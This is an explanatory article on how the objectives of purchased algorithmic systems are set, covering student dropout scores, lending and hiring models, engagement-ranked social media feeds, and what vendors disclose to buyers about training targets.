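# What purchased algorithmic systems are optimized for: how the objective is set, who can change it, and what follows

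## What an objective is, and who sets it in a purchased system

An off-the-shelf algorithmic system is software that one organization builds and then sells or licenses to many others in largely the same form. Hospitals buy such systems to score patients, colleges to flag students who may drop out, landlords to set rents, and offices to answer questions and draft text. The vendor builds and sells the system, and the buyer, which laws often call the "deployer", acquires it and uses it on people or markets.

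The objective of a purchased algorithmic system is a quantity that its builders try to make as large or as small as possible, such as prediction error, revenue, or the number of clicks on an advertisement. It is rarely the same as the buyer's purpose, because a purpose such as "help the students who need it" is not yet a number. *AI and Procurement* (Sloane, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2021), a primer for public agencies, warns that builders typically optimize an AI system for one particular goal, which may fit the job an agency gives the system well or badly.

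### The parts of a student risk score

Infinite Campus, a Minnesota company, sells software that schools use to keep attendance, grades and discipline records. One feature gives each student a GRAD (Graduation Related Analytic Data) score between 50 and 150, where a low score means a high risk of dropping out. Christie, Jarratt and colleagues (2019) explained in *Machine-Learned School Dropout Early Warning at Scale* how they built the model for the company, which has since revised it.

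The training data are the past cases from which a model learns. Here they came from schools in 32 states, with one row for each student in each school year, about 6.4 million labelled rows. Each row held about 70 predictors, including the share of class time the student attended, course grades, behaviour incidents and changes of address, along with averages for the student's school, district and ZIP code. The developers fitted the model on 45% of the rows, used 5% to decide when to stop training, and kept half for testing.

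The target, also called the label or target variable, is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Here it was a tag reading "needs early warning". A row had the tag if the student's record showed that they dropped out, repeated a grade, were demoted or were expelled in that year or any later one. For example, an eighth-grader's row for 2014 had the tag if the student dropped out in 2016. A row had the opposite tag only if the student was confirmed to have graduated. The training data excluded students who had transferred out of the company's records or were still enrolled. About 16% of the training rows had the warning tag.

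Strictly speaking, the objective was a penalty on wrong probabilities. The software built a series of small decision trees to reduce the total gap between the predicted chance of a warning tag and the tags in the records. The developers then converted each probability to the 50–150 scale, stretching the low-risk end and squeezing the high-risk end, because they thought counselors most needed to tell low risk from moderate risk. As a result, a counselor cannot read a student's chance of dropping out directly from the score. This matters for calibration, which is agreement between a score and the average outcome of the people who receive it. A model can put people in nearly the right order and still be poorly calibrated. If it is well calibrated, about 30% of the students it gives a 30% risk go on to have the bad outcome.

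A score has no effect until a decision rule turns it into an action. The rule may be a cut-off or an instruction such as "take the top 3%". In Infinite Campus' *Early Warning (State Edition)*, the current manual, the default settings mark the lowest-scoring 5% of students as high risk and the next group, up to 21%, as medium risk. Staff can change these percentages. Education Week (2024) reported that districts in several states use the score to pick out individual students for attention. Nevada uses it to distribute money. *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025) reports that each October the state finds the score below which the lowest fifth of its students fall. A district then receives an extra 35% of the base amount for each student at or below that score, unless the student already qualifies for special education or for the higher English-learner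 rate. The extra amount was $3,294 per student in fiscal year 2025. Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm* reported that the number of students Nevada counted as at risk fell from 288,000 to about 63,000 when the state adopted this rule.

The last part is the business measure, the figure managers use to judge whether the product is worth having. For a vendor it is usually revenue or the share of clients who renew, and for a school it might be the graduation rate. Neither is used to train the GRAD score. Christie and colleagues judged their model by how well it ordered students, measured by a statistic called AUC, and it scored 0.941. This means that, given a random student-year with the warning tag and a random one without, the model ranks the tagged one as riskier about 94 times in 100. That is a strong result, but it does not show whether more students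 graduate, which depends on what schools do with the lists and the money. Tanner and colleagues did not study how Nevada's at-risk funding affected results.

### From a vague aim to a column of data

Somebody had to decide that "at risk" meant that particular tag, and descriptions of the score still differ. The company's manual presents it mainly as the likelihood of promotion to the next grade, while Tanner and colleagues present it as the likelihood of graduating on time. These outcomes are related, but a student can miss one and achieve the other. Neither is the same as needing help. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), a study of early-warning systems in colleges, cites critics who hold that the likelihood of dropping out is an unreliable guide to whether a student needs help. A measurable target that stands in for something harder to measure is called a proxy.

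Data scientists call turning an aim into a target "problem formulation". Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, studied it during six months of fieldwork at an American e-commerce company, where one of them worked as a data scientist. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. Its managers wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads, so that dealers would keep buying them. The business measure was churn, the rate at which clients leave.

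Nobody at CarCorp could say exactly what made a lead good. The staff first agreed that a good lead was a person whom a dealer could finance. Dealers had different standards, so the task became matching each person to the dealer most likely to approve the loan. That required records of dealers' past decisions, which few dealers shared. The team then turned to credit scores, which it had for about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges that differed between suppliers. Market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of approval, so the team defined a good lead as a person with a score above 500. Too many people had scores between 476 and 525, where the models did little better than chance, and the company halted the project.

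Under the matching version, nearly everyone would have had some chance of reaching a dealer, while under the credit-score version, people with scores below 500 might never have reached one. But matching would also have copied any prejudices in the dealers' past decisions, and the credit-score version might have led dealers to consider people they used to turn away. Passi and Barocas do not say which version was better, and it is hard to see how anyone could without first saying which of those harms matters more. The staff did not discuss the choice in those terms. They decided mostly on the basis of the data they had and the price of the data they lacked.

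One project at one company is weak evidence for a general pattern, but later interviews found something similar. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) asked fifteen data scientists in education and health care how they had constructed their targets. The data scientists described making do with existing data and switching targets when the first proved too hard to predict. They considered validity, meaning whether the target captures what it should, alongside simplicity, predictability, portability to other settings, and the resources required. Guerdan and colleagues are fairly sympathetic to this improvisation, which sometimes produced solutions that advance planning would have missed. However, a buyer can't tell from the finished product which targets its builders considered and rejected.

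In hiring, the choice of target can disadvantage some groups of applicants. Passi and Barocas suggest that an employer who wants software to find "good" employees might define them by sales figures, because these are easy to monitor. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, considers another definition, employees who are rarely late. If poorer people live further from work and depend on unreliable transport, and people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, that target disadvantages them however well they do the job. This is label choice bias, which is unequal treatment that arises because the chosen target differs from the real goal by different amounts for different groups. Ordinary accuracy tests may not reveal it. Passi and Barocas give the example of using arrests as a proxy for crime. If police arrest one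 group more readily than another for the same conduct, the test data contain the same distortion as the training data, and a model that reproduces it will look accurate.

### What an optimization counts

Choosing a target is one of several value judgements in such a system. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) sets out the others by going through the standard form of an optimization problem. Such a problem has a decision variable *x*, which represents what the decision-maker can change; an objective *f(x)*, which assigns a value to each choice; and constraints, which rule some choices out. The solution is the permitted *x* with the highest *f(x)*, or the lowest if the aim is to minimize *f*.

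A value can enter as part of the objective, where more of it is always better and it trades off against everything else in the objective, or as a constraint, which only has to be met. Suppose a city requires a developer to make at least 20 of 100 flats rent-stabilized, and each of those flats earns less than one at the market rent. The most profitable plan contains exactly 20, because a twenty-first would help a tenant but reduce profit. Laufer and colleagues observe that solutions tend to fall at the limits set by constraints, so a value expressed as a constraint often gets only the minimum required. They compare two ways for a city to provide transport: a private company that maximizes profit subject to a required level of access for poor neighbourhoods, and a public agency that maximizes access subject to a budget. Both take account of money and access, but they can leave those neighbourhoods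 with very different service.

Whatever appears in neither place has a weight of zero. Laufer and colleagues imagine a shirt company that minimizes the cost of its textiles and so switches to a factory with dangerous working conditions. The formula would look the same whether the designer forgot about working conditions or left them out on purpose.

The GRAD score has an omission of this sort. Its training penalizes errors in predicting the warning tag, but includes no measure of how much a student would gain from extra help. Infinite Campus supplies separate "impact" scores, which forecast how much an intervention on, for example, attendance would change a student's GRAD score, but Nevada's funding rule uses the overall score.

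### Predicting, choosing and generating

Fitting a predictive model is an optimization, as Laufer and colleagues point out. To fit a line to a set of points, for example, the software chooses the slope and intercept that minimize the squared errors. But the decision variables in this optimization are only the numbers inside the model. What happens to a person depends on the decision rule that somebody adds afterwards, and a buyer can often change that rule without changing the model.

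Other systems choose the action directly, such as the price of a flat or the advertisement a person sees, and the objective is typically revenue or engagement. Passi and Barocas recount a published example from American college admissions, where universities calculate how large a discount will sway each applicant. A $20,000 scholarship can cover a year's full tuition for one needy student. Split into four, it can attract four wealthier students who each pay the remaining $15,000, which brings in $240,000 over four years. The second plan is much better if the objective is tuition revenue. With a different objective, such as the most diverse class that reaches a certain graduation rate, a university could use the same data to favour different applicants.

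Buyers will find it harder to connect the objectives of text-generating systems with any purpose. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Developers then commonly train it further with a reward model, a second model that learns from human raters' judgements how to score the language model's answers. The raters' preferences are a proxy too, for something like usefulness or truth.

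*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) sorts the 409 entries in the Canadian government's AI register by the kind of support they give officials. The categories include informational systems such as document chatbots, predictive systems such as risk scores for courier parcels, and prescriptive systems that recommend actions or route cases. Under this scheme, a risk score becomes prescriptive once an agency uses it to route cases.

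### Who decides what

In the college systems that McConvey and colleagues examined, the vendor selects the predictors, defines the outcome, assembles the training data and sets the optimization target. The college keeps the scores, its own student records, and the thresholds at which it flags someone. With those it can make post-hoc adjustments, which change a model's outputs without changing the model. The contract usually prevents the college from changing anything else. Advisors work through lists they didn't help design, and students bear the errors, generally without seeing them. Some colleges instead license tools that build a model automatically from the college's own data, but data scientists at the Ontario college in the study said they could see little of that process and could not adjust the algorithms the tools selected. They could only add new kinds of data.

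Nevada's arrangement is similar. The company published the 75 factors behind the score but kept their weights secret. The state sets the cut-off and the money attached to it. Districts enter the data, and their funding depends on the result. Washoe County's at-risk funding fell from $15 million to $10 million in 2024, the Great Basin Sun reported.

Vendors may try to influence even the cut-off, which is plainly the buyer's to set. Educate Nevada Now (2024), an advocacy group opposed to the new definition, told the state's school funding commission that a promotional video from Infinite Campus had advertised how easily a customer could adjust the score to the number of students it wanted to serve. The group concluded that Nevada had started from that number and worked backwards. The commission's chair, Guy Hobbs, defended the narrower group of students, arguing that spreading the money over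 more students dilutes it. The two sides disagree about whether the choice was good, but both describe a choice about budgets, which no model could have made from the data. Sloane and colleagues note that vendors sometimes shape an agency's idea of what it needs even before it invites bids.

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) states that governments procure most public-sector AI from private vendors. American federal figures broadly support this. Agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, and over 1,600 of the entries include details of how the system was developed. Contractors had a part in about 63% of those systems, and in 72% of the ones in full operation, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). These shares include systems that contractors wrote to a single agency's order or built jointly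 with its staff, and in those cases the agency may have had much more say over the target than a school district has over a GRAD score. The inventory also has large gaps. Most entries lack details of development, and the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community are left out, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. In Canada, by contrast, Das and colleagues found that federal bodies had developed 43.3% of registered systems in-house and obtained 38.1% from outside vendors.

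## How training data and a target together determine what a system does

To train a predictive model, the software searches a family of possible functions, such as straight lines, for the one with the lowest loss, the total penalty for wrong predictions on the training data. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues, 2023) writes this search as min *L(h; D)*, where *D* is the data, *h* is a candidate function and *L* is its loss on those data. The buyer's purpose does not appear in this expression, so it can influence the result only if someone considers it when choosing the data, the target, the loss or the family of functions.

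### What the search finds

Suppose a lender's records contain ten past borrowers who look identical, with the same income, the same debts and the same values for everything else the model can use. Three of them defaulted and seven repaid. The target is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment. Because the inputs are the same, any function has to give all ten borrowers the same prediction, *m*. If the loss is squared error, a common choice, the total for the ten is

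3(1 − *m*)² + 7*m*²

This is 3 when *m* is 0 and 2.5 when *m* is 0.5. It is lowest, at 2.1, when *m* is 0.3, the share of the ten who defaulted.

The same thing happens with any set of recorded outcomes *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ. The slope of Σ(*y*ᵢ − *m*)² is −2Σ(*y*ᵢ − *m*), and this is zero only where *m* equals the average of the outcomes. So with enough data and a flexible enough family of functions, training approaches

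*f\*(x)* = E[*Y* | *X* = *x*]

which is the average recorded target *Y* among people with inputs *x*. The logarithmic loss that developers often use for yes-or-no targets has its minimum in the same place. Some other losses do not. If the lender penalized the plain size of each error instead of its square, the best prediction for the ten borrowers would be 0, because most of them repaid.

Real records seldom contain ten identical people, so the software has to rely on people who are similar. A simple function may also miss the true average badly for some inputs. More data and better methods reduce these errors by bringing the predictions closer to *f\**, but they don't change *f\** itself, which depends on the inputs, what was recorded as the target, and the population the records came from.

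A model's predictions reflect average outcomes in the population it was trained on. If a bank buys a model trained on data from a region with high unemployment, the model will predict that region's default rates for the bank's applicants, except where the inputs capture the difference. Records also tend to be missing for whole classes of people. A lender knows whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it turned away would have. Once a model is in use, its selections affect which outcomes are available to train the next version.

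### Two loans to give

A decision rule turns a prediction into an action. Suppose a lender has three applicants but money for only two loans, and loses 600 whenever a borrower defaults.

| Applicant | Risk of default | Profit if repaid | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 40 | 27.2 |
| B | 10% | 250 | 165 |
| C | 20% | 300 | 120 |

The expected profit is the chance of repayment times the profit on a repaid loan, minus the chance of default times 600. For A this is 0.98 × 40 − 0.02 × 600 = 27.2. A lender that wants the fewest defaults lends to A and B, while one that wants the most profit lends to B and C. Both lenders can use the same model, and an accuracy test would give both the same result because the predictions are identical.

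Suppose the lender still maximizes expected profit, but its records show that 35% of past borrowers like C defaulted, instead of 20%. C's expected profit becomes 0.65 × 300 − 0.35 × 600 = −15, and the lender goes back to A and B. C's expected profit is 300 − 900*p*, where *p* is the risk of default, so it falls below A's 27.2 once *p* passes about 30.3%, before the lender would expect to lose money on C. An outsider who sees only that a lender chose A and B therefore can't tell whether it is trying to avoid defaults or trying to make a profit using data that show a higher default rate among people like C.

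The records might show 35% because they come from a bad year or a poorer region, or because of how the target is defined. Watson-Daniels and colleagues point out that creditors have to decide how many months of missed payments count as "default". A strict definition includes borrowers who fall behind and then catch up, and most of those loans cost the lender far less than 600. If the lender switched to a strict definition but kept using 600 in its calculation, it would turn C away by mistake.

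A lender that wants the most profit also needs the model's risk estimates to be accurate, not just in the right order. If a badly calibrated model doubles every risk, to 4%, 20% and 40%, the order is still right, so a lender that wants the fewest defaults still chooses A and B. But the expected profits become 14.4, 80 and −60, so the lender that wants the most profit drops C, which it should have kept. A good AUC would not reveal the problem, because AUC measures only the order.

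### Why more accuracy does not repair a wrong target

Write *G* for the outcome the buyer cares about and *Y* for the target in the records. Then

E[*Y* | *x*] = E[*G* | *x*] + E[*Y* − *G* | *x*]

The last term is the average gap between the target and the goal for people with inputs *x*. If the gap is the same for everyone, it shifts every score by the same amount, and a rule such as "take the top 3%" still selects the same people. If the gap is larger for some people than for others, the ranking can change. When the gap differs between groups, the result is label choice bias.

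Better training brings the predictions closer to the left-hand side of the equation, which includes the gap. Greater accuracy can even make things worse, because a better model will reproduce the pattern in the gap that a crude model may miss.

Recruitment data from a Fortune 500 company show that accuracy can be misleading. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024) used 88,666 applications the company received between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants after reading their applications, and about one interview in ten led to a hire. The researchers built one model to predict whom the recruiters would interview and another to predict whom the firm would hire after an interview.

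The recruiter model had an AUC of 0.77 at predicting who would get an interview, while the hiring model had an AUC of only 0.64 at predicting who would be hired. Yet among applicants who had interviews, those with high scores from the recruiter model were no more likely to get the job, and if anything slightly less likely. The researchers also compared applicants whom one model rated highly and the other did not. The firm had hired 17–20% of those rated highly only by the hiring model and 5–8% of those rated highly only by the recruiter model.

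The two AUC figures are not comparable, because each measures success at a different task on a different set of applicants. A buyer who compared them would choose the wrong product. According to Li and colleagues, commercial tools commonly predict the recruiter's decision. This lets the vendor train on every past application, whereas interview outcomes exist only for people who were interviewed. Some developers instead count everyone who was never interviewed as a person the firm would not have hired, which also brings the recruiters' judgement into the target.

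The company assigned applications to its screeners at random, and some screeners were much stricter than others. If the screeners could recognize good applicants, the strict ones should have sent stronger people to interview, but their choices did no better than those of the lenient screeners. This makes it less likely that the recruiters' preferences only appear useless because the recruiters had already removed the weakest applicants.

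### When the target is people's behaviour

Many systems have clicks, applications or purchases as their targets, because people produce these records in large numbers. Bied, Caillou and colleagues examine what this does to job recommendations in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026). In their model, a person applies for a vacancy if its appeal exceeds a minimum, and the minimum is higher for jobs that are hard to get, because applications take effort and rejections hurt. The amount by which the appeal exceeds the minimum is the surplus, Δ. If *p* is the chance that an application succeeds, and σ is the size of the random differences in people's tastes, the value of showing someone a vacancy is

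Γ = *p*σ log(1 + e^(Δ/σ))

When the random part is small and the surplus is positive, this is close to *p* × Δ.

In an invented example, a museum job has a surplus of 50 and a 10% chance of success, an office job has 20 and 50%, and a warehouse job has 5 and 90%. People are most likely to apply for the museum job, so a system built to predict applications ranks it first. A system built to predict whether an application will succeed ranks the warehouse job first. But the office job is worth the most to the job seeker, at about 10, compared with about 5 for the museum job and 4.5 for the warehouse job, so neither system recommends the best one. An application is evidence that a person thought the job worth trying for, but it is weak evidence of how much they stood to gain.

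Bied and colleagues then ran two randomized field experiments with the French public employment service. The service had two existing systems, one that matched vacancies to people's stated preferences and one that predicted hires. In the first experiment, job seekers responded better to combinations of the two than to either alone. The second experiment added a system based on predicted applications and another that approximated the value formula above. Both did much better than the original systems, especially in clicks and applications. On the researchers' measure of welfare, the approximation to the formula did slightly better than the system that predicted applications.

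That measure comes from their own model of job search, so it partly reflects their assumptions. Still, the result is a useful check on the theory, because a target that is wrong in principle can do little harm in practice if it correlates strongly enough with the goal.

### How much reasonable targets disagree

Often no target is obviously right. A housing agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a tool that adds up three predictions about a homeless person for the next twelve months: inpatient mental health care, a jail booking, and four or more emergency room visits. Each is a plausible sign of need. The tool weights them equally, but different weights would put different people at the front of the queue.

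Watson-Daniels and colleagues measured how much such choices matter. They trained three linear models with the same inputs on a partly synthetic copy of hospital records, which other researchers had released after studying a score that predicted patients' costs as a proxy for their medical needs. One model predicted total costs, one predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. They then selected the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model, as the hospital's programme for high-risk patients did.

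The lists were about equally good by the usual standards, with the selected patients' share of each outcome differing by less than 5 percentage points between models. But the proportion of Black patients on the lists differed by more than 10 points. The researchers also searched for the weighted average of the three predictions that would select the most Black patients. It put 5% of the weight on total costs, none on avoidable costs and 95% on chronic illness. The resulting list still captured a reasonable share of all three outcomes.

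They then let the weights vary freely, and nearly 5% of patients were on the list under some weights and off it under others. For comparison, they kept a single target and considered all the linear models that predicted it almost as well as the best one. Switching among these models changed the selection of slightly more than 2% of patients when the target was total costs, and slightly more than 1% when it was chronic illness. The comparison is rough, because the paper defines the 5% as a share of all patients and the smaller figures as shares of the patients selected. But it suggests that a vendor's choice of target can matter more to an individual patient than later fine-tuning of the model.

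When the programme had room for the top 10% of patients, more than half of those selected were the same under every set of weights. Watson-Daniels and colleagues call these patients "stable points" and argue that decisions about them are easier to justify. The other selections, which depend on the weights, are harder to defend to a patient who just missed a place.

### Changing the objective of a hiring model

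In the main part of their study, Li and colleagues kept the applicants, inputs and target the same and changed what the selection was meant to achieve. They used past records rather than a live trial. Two models started with the same predictions of whether the firm would hire an applicant it interviewed, which the researchers fitted to the 2,617 people interviewed among the 48,719 applicants from 2016 and 2017. Each model then selected as many people for interview from the 39,947 applications from 2018 and 2019 as the recruiters had.

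The conventional model chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other model added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance + 1.96 × *B*

Here *B* is larger for applicants whose characteristics are unusual in the training data. The bonus is meant to help the firm learn about kinds of applicants it has seldom interviewed, which may improve later choices. After every 100 applications, the researchers added the known outcomes of each model's choices to its training data and refitted it.

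| | Recruiters | Highest predicted chance | Predicted chance plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of interviews | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of interviews | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share of interviewees hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Both models would have roughly tripled the proportion of interviews that ended in a hire. But the conventional model would have more than halved the share of interviews going to Black and Hispanic applicants, while the model with the bonus would have more than doubled it. Increasing diversity was not part of that model's objective, but Black and Hispanic applicants received slightly larger bonuses on average, partly because there were fewer of them in the data. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the inputs, the share fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure.

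The hiring rates for the two models are estimates, because nobody knows how applicants who weren't interviewed would have done. The researchers inferred the rates from interviewed applicants with similar records. This works only if the recruiters weren't acting on something the records leave out, and the comparison of strict and lenient screeners suggests they weren't. A more basic limit is that "hired" is the firm's own judgement. Of the nearly 49,000 applicants from 2016 and 2017, only 296 had ratings of their later performance, too few to build a model that predicted good work. The bonus also shrinks as data accumulate, and Li and colleagues accept that the gain in diversity would not last if the newly interviewed applicants turned out to be weaker.

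Changing the target slightly also had a large effect. The researchers repeated the exercise with "received an offer" instead of "was hired", so the target no longer depended on whether the applicant accepted. The Black and Hispanic share of interviews fell below 2% under the conventional model and was about 15% with the bonus. Few buyers would think to ask a vendor whether its product predicts offers or hires.

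In any case, buyers might have trouble finding a hiring tool that explores in this way. Li and colleagues found no report of a firm using such exploration to screen applicants, and believed that most commercial hiring tools simply favoured the applicants with the highest predicted scores.

### Ranking a feed for clicks or for what people say they want

Social media feeds are a useful example because researchers can rank the same posts for the same users in different ways, although organizations do not license feeds as they do hiring software. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, reposts and staying on a post for at least two minutes. Its own tests had shown that this ranking made people spend more time on the platform than a chronological feed did.

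*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes an audit of Twitter's ranking with 806 American users recruited in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that the ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the posts in random order. For each one, they reported the emotions it expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

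The researchers reported the differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on the ordinary spread of each measure. Compared with the chronological posts, the posts chosen for engagement expressed more anger (0.47 SD), were more partisan (0.24 SD) and showed more hostility to the other political side (0.24 SD). They also left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17 SD). Although the engagement ranking succeeded at holding people's attention, users said they liked its posts only slightly more than the chronological ones overall (0.06 SD), and they liked its political posts less (0.18 SD).

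Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same posts. They scored each post 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not, and kept the ten highest. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's. However, most of the improvement came from removing posts by the user's political opponents and posts hostile to the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed at about the same level. Users had asked for fewer posts that annoyed them, not for a less divisive feed. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated posts by favouring the less hostile ones, hostility fell without the feed becoming more one-sided.

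The audit has limits. The new feed could draw on only about twenty posts per person, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the audit measured reactions to single posts, not lasting changes in attitude.

### What later feed experiments add

Later experiments changed the feeds people used every day. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025), a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down in people's X feeds for a week. Among the 1,256 people who completed the study, those who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 points colder, each compared with a control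 group. The researchers found no significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes, though they thought a larger study might detect small ones.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, by Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), was larger and much longer. It assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 American election. Some alternatives promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, for example, and another added news from a range of credible sources. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by about 1.5 points out of 100. Daily time fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so if X was trying to maximize the time people spent there, its usual feed had not fully done so.

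These effects are small, and the main result on polarization barely reached statistical significance in a study that examined ten outcomes. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so the effect of a change across a whole platform could be larger. People also reported slightly worse experiences, mainly under the alternatives that added news or posts contradicting political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news. An objective that improves one outcome can evidently leave others unchanged or make them slightly worse.

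Platforms have also begun to use survey answers in the ranking itself. In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta asked users of a video feed how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They trained a model on the answers and used it to raise or lower videos in the live ranking. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, reported content fell by 1.4% and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%. The result served the company's interest, and users also complained less. But the survey question was still about returning to the platform, which is what the company wants, and two weeks is too short to show whether users were better off.

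In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned 4,965 American users to X's algorithmic feed or its chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. Surprisingly, switching the algorithm's objective off by moving people the other way produced no comparable change in their views. Neither switch significantly affected hostility between the parties, which Piccardi and colleagues had changed by targeting particular kinds of post.

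Gauthier and colleagues trace the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithmic feed led some users to follow conservative activists, and these users kept following them after switching to the chronological feed. Because a chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, they kept seeing the activists' posts even though the engagement ranking no longer determined what they saw.

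## Finding out what a product is optimized for

To find out a product's objective, a buyer can ask the vendor, read the documents the vendor supplies, or study how the product behaves. A precise answer from the vendor would save a lot of testing, but buyers often don't get one, partly because a widely used questionnaire omits the question.

### Questions for the vendor

Five questions cover most of what a buyer needs to know:

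- What exactly does the system predict or maximize?
- Over what period?
- Who recorded the outcomes in the training data?
- Which people or cases did the training data include?
- By what measure does the vendor approve new versions?

To find out what a product is optimized for, the buyer needs the rule the developers used to count past cases as positive or negative, or to leave them out. A label such as "dropout risk" is too vague. Small differences in the rule can matter. For example, the hiring models chose noticeably different groups of applicants depending on whether they predicted offers or hires.

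The prediction period affects who gets a high score. A model that predicts leaving college before next term will tend to flag students in a sudden crisis, while one that predicts leaving without a degree will give more weight to students who are slowly falling behind. Longer periods also mean older data, because developers have to wait for the outcomes. It also matters who records the outcome. A school's discipline data, for example, contain only the incidents that staff chose to write up. Finally, a model trained on other people's students or patients may misestimate the risks for the buyer's own.

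Buyers can easily overlook how a vendor decides which new versions to release. Suppose a vendor trains ten models on the same target, tries each with some of its customers, and releases the one with the highest renewal rate. The vendor has then selected the product for renewals, even though it trained none of the models to increase them.

Some buyers are still asking more basic questions. *Transparency in the procurement of algorithmic systems* reports on two workshops that the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of British regulators, held with 23 vendors and buyers in autumn 2022. Participants recalled procurement teams asking whether a product contained an algorithm at all. Vendors complained about template questionnaires full of questions that did not apply to their products. The DRCF's examples of what the two sides usually tell each other include the system's inputs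 and outputs, the training data and the performance metrics, but not the target.

A performance figure means little unless the buyer knows the target, since "90% accurate" could refer to any outcome. Some vendors at the workshops accused competitors of quoting whichever metric was highest. A vendor can also make a product look better by testing it on easy data, such as photographs taken in ideal conditions for a system that estimates age, or by leaving out groups it handles badly.

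### What vendors put in writing

American local governments have tried to standardize the questions they ask vendors. According to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*, a short history of the coalition, the city's privacy staff found vendors hesitant to share information about privacy and data use. Other agencies had the same trouble, and about 50 of them met in November 2023 to form what became the GovAI Coalition. It now has more than 600 member organizations. Its main tool for questioning vendors is the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions.

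Kuehnert and colleagues studied 39 sheets that vendors had completed by October 2025, and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. They scored the sheets on a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, where 1 means little or no relevant information and 3 means specific information. Vendors did best at describing what their products were for and where they should not be used, and 16 sheets scored 3 on this.

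Twenty-two sheets scored 1 on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Another ten scored 2, typically because they named a type of data, such as old permit files from city departments, without naming the cities.

Twenty-one sheets gave no performance results, though 18 of these mentioned a metric. Vendors that did give figures described their test data only as "internal" or "proprietary", if at all, and none had used a public dataset that would let a buyer compare products. Some gave business results instead, such as a 70–90% cut in report-writing time, which doesn't show whether the reports are any good.

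Neither of the GovAI Coalition's forms, the *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, which has 23 boxes, and the *FactSheet for AI Systems*, which has 24, includes a question about the system's objective. Both cover its purpose, training data, outputs and performance metrics. A careful vendor could state the objective in any of these boxes, but could also fill in every box without mentioning it. The box on updates covers how often they come and whether the customer can refuse them, but not how the vendor decides that a new version is better.

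The 23-box form comes with sample answers from an imaginary company that sells software for classifying sounds. The company names its training dataset and gives an AUC of 0.968, but does not explain who labelled the sounds or what errors the training penalized. The omission is fairly harmless here because people mostly agree about what a barking dog sounds like. In a product that identifies at-risk students, the same omission would hide the most important choice, because people agree much less about which students are at risk.

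More specific questions can be harder for vendors to evade. The City of San José's *Vendor FactSheet for Algorithmic Systems* requires vendors to say whether they calculated performance metrics on the training data, a practice that would make a model look better than it is. A similar question about what the product is optimized for would add little to the form's length.

### Trade secrets and other reasons for vague answers

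Vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that they worried about competitors reading the sheets, since public-records laws could expose anything they wrote to a government. Small firms without legal departments were especially cautious. One vendor would not describe its methods because "that's our edge". The British vendors feared that customers might use technical details to rebuild the product. The DRCF adds that firms can break competition law by exchanging sensitive information with competitors.

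Many vendors also build on models from other companies, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and do not know what data those companies used, so they cannot answer the question even if they want to.

Marketing also influences the completed sheets. The coalition publishes them in a searchable registry, and some vendors treated theirs as advertisements. Not every buyer minded; a finance specialist in one city's management office reported caring only about how the product solved the problem, not about the programming.

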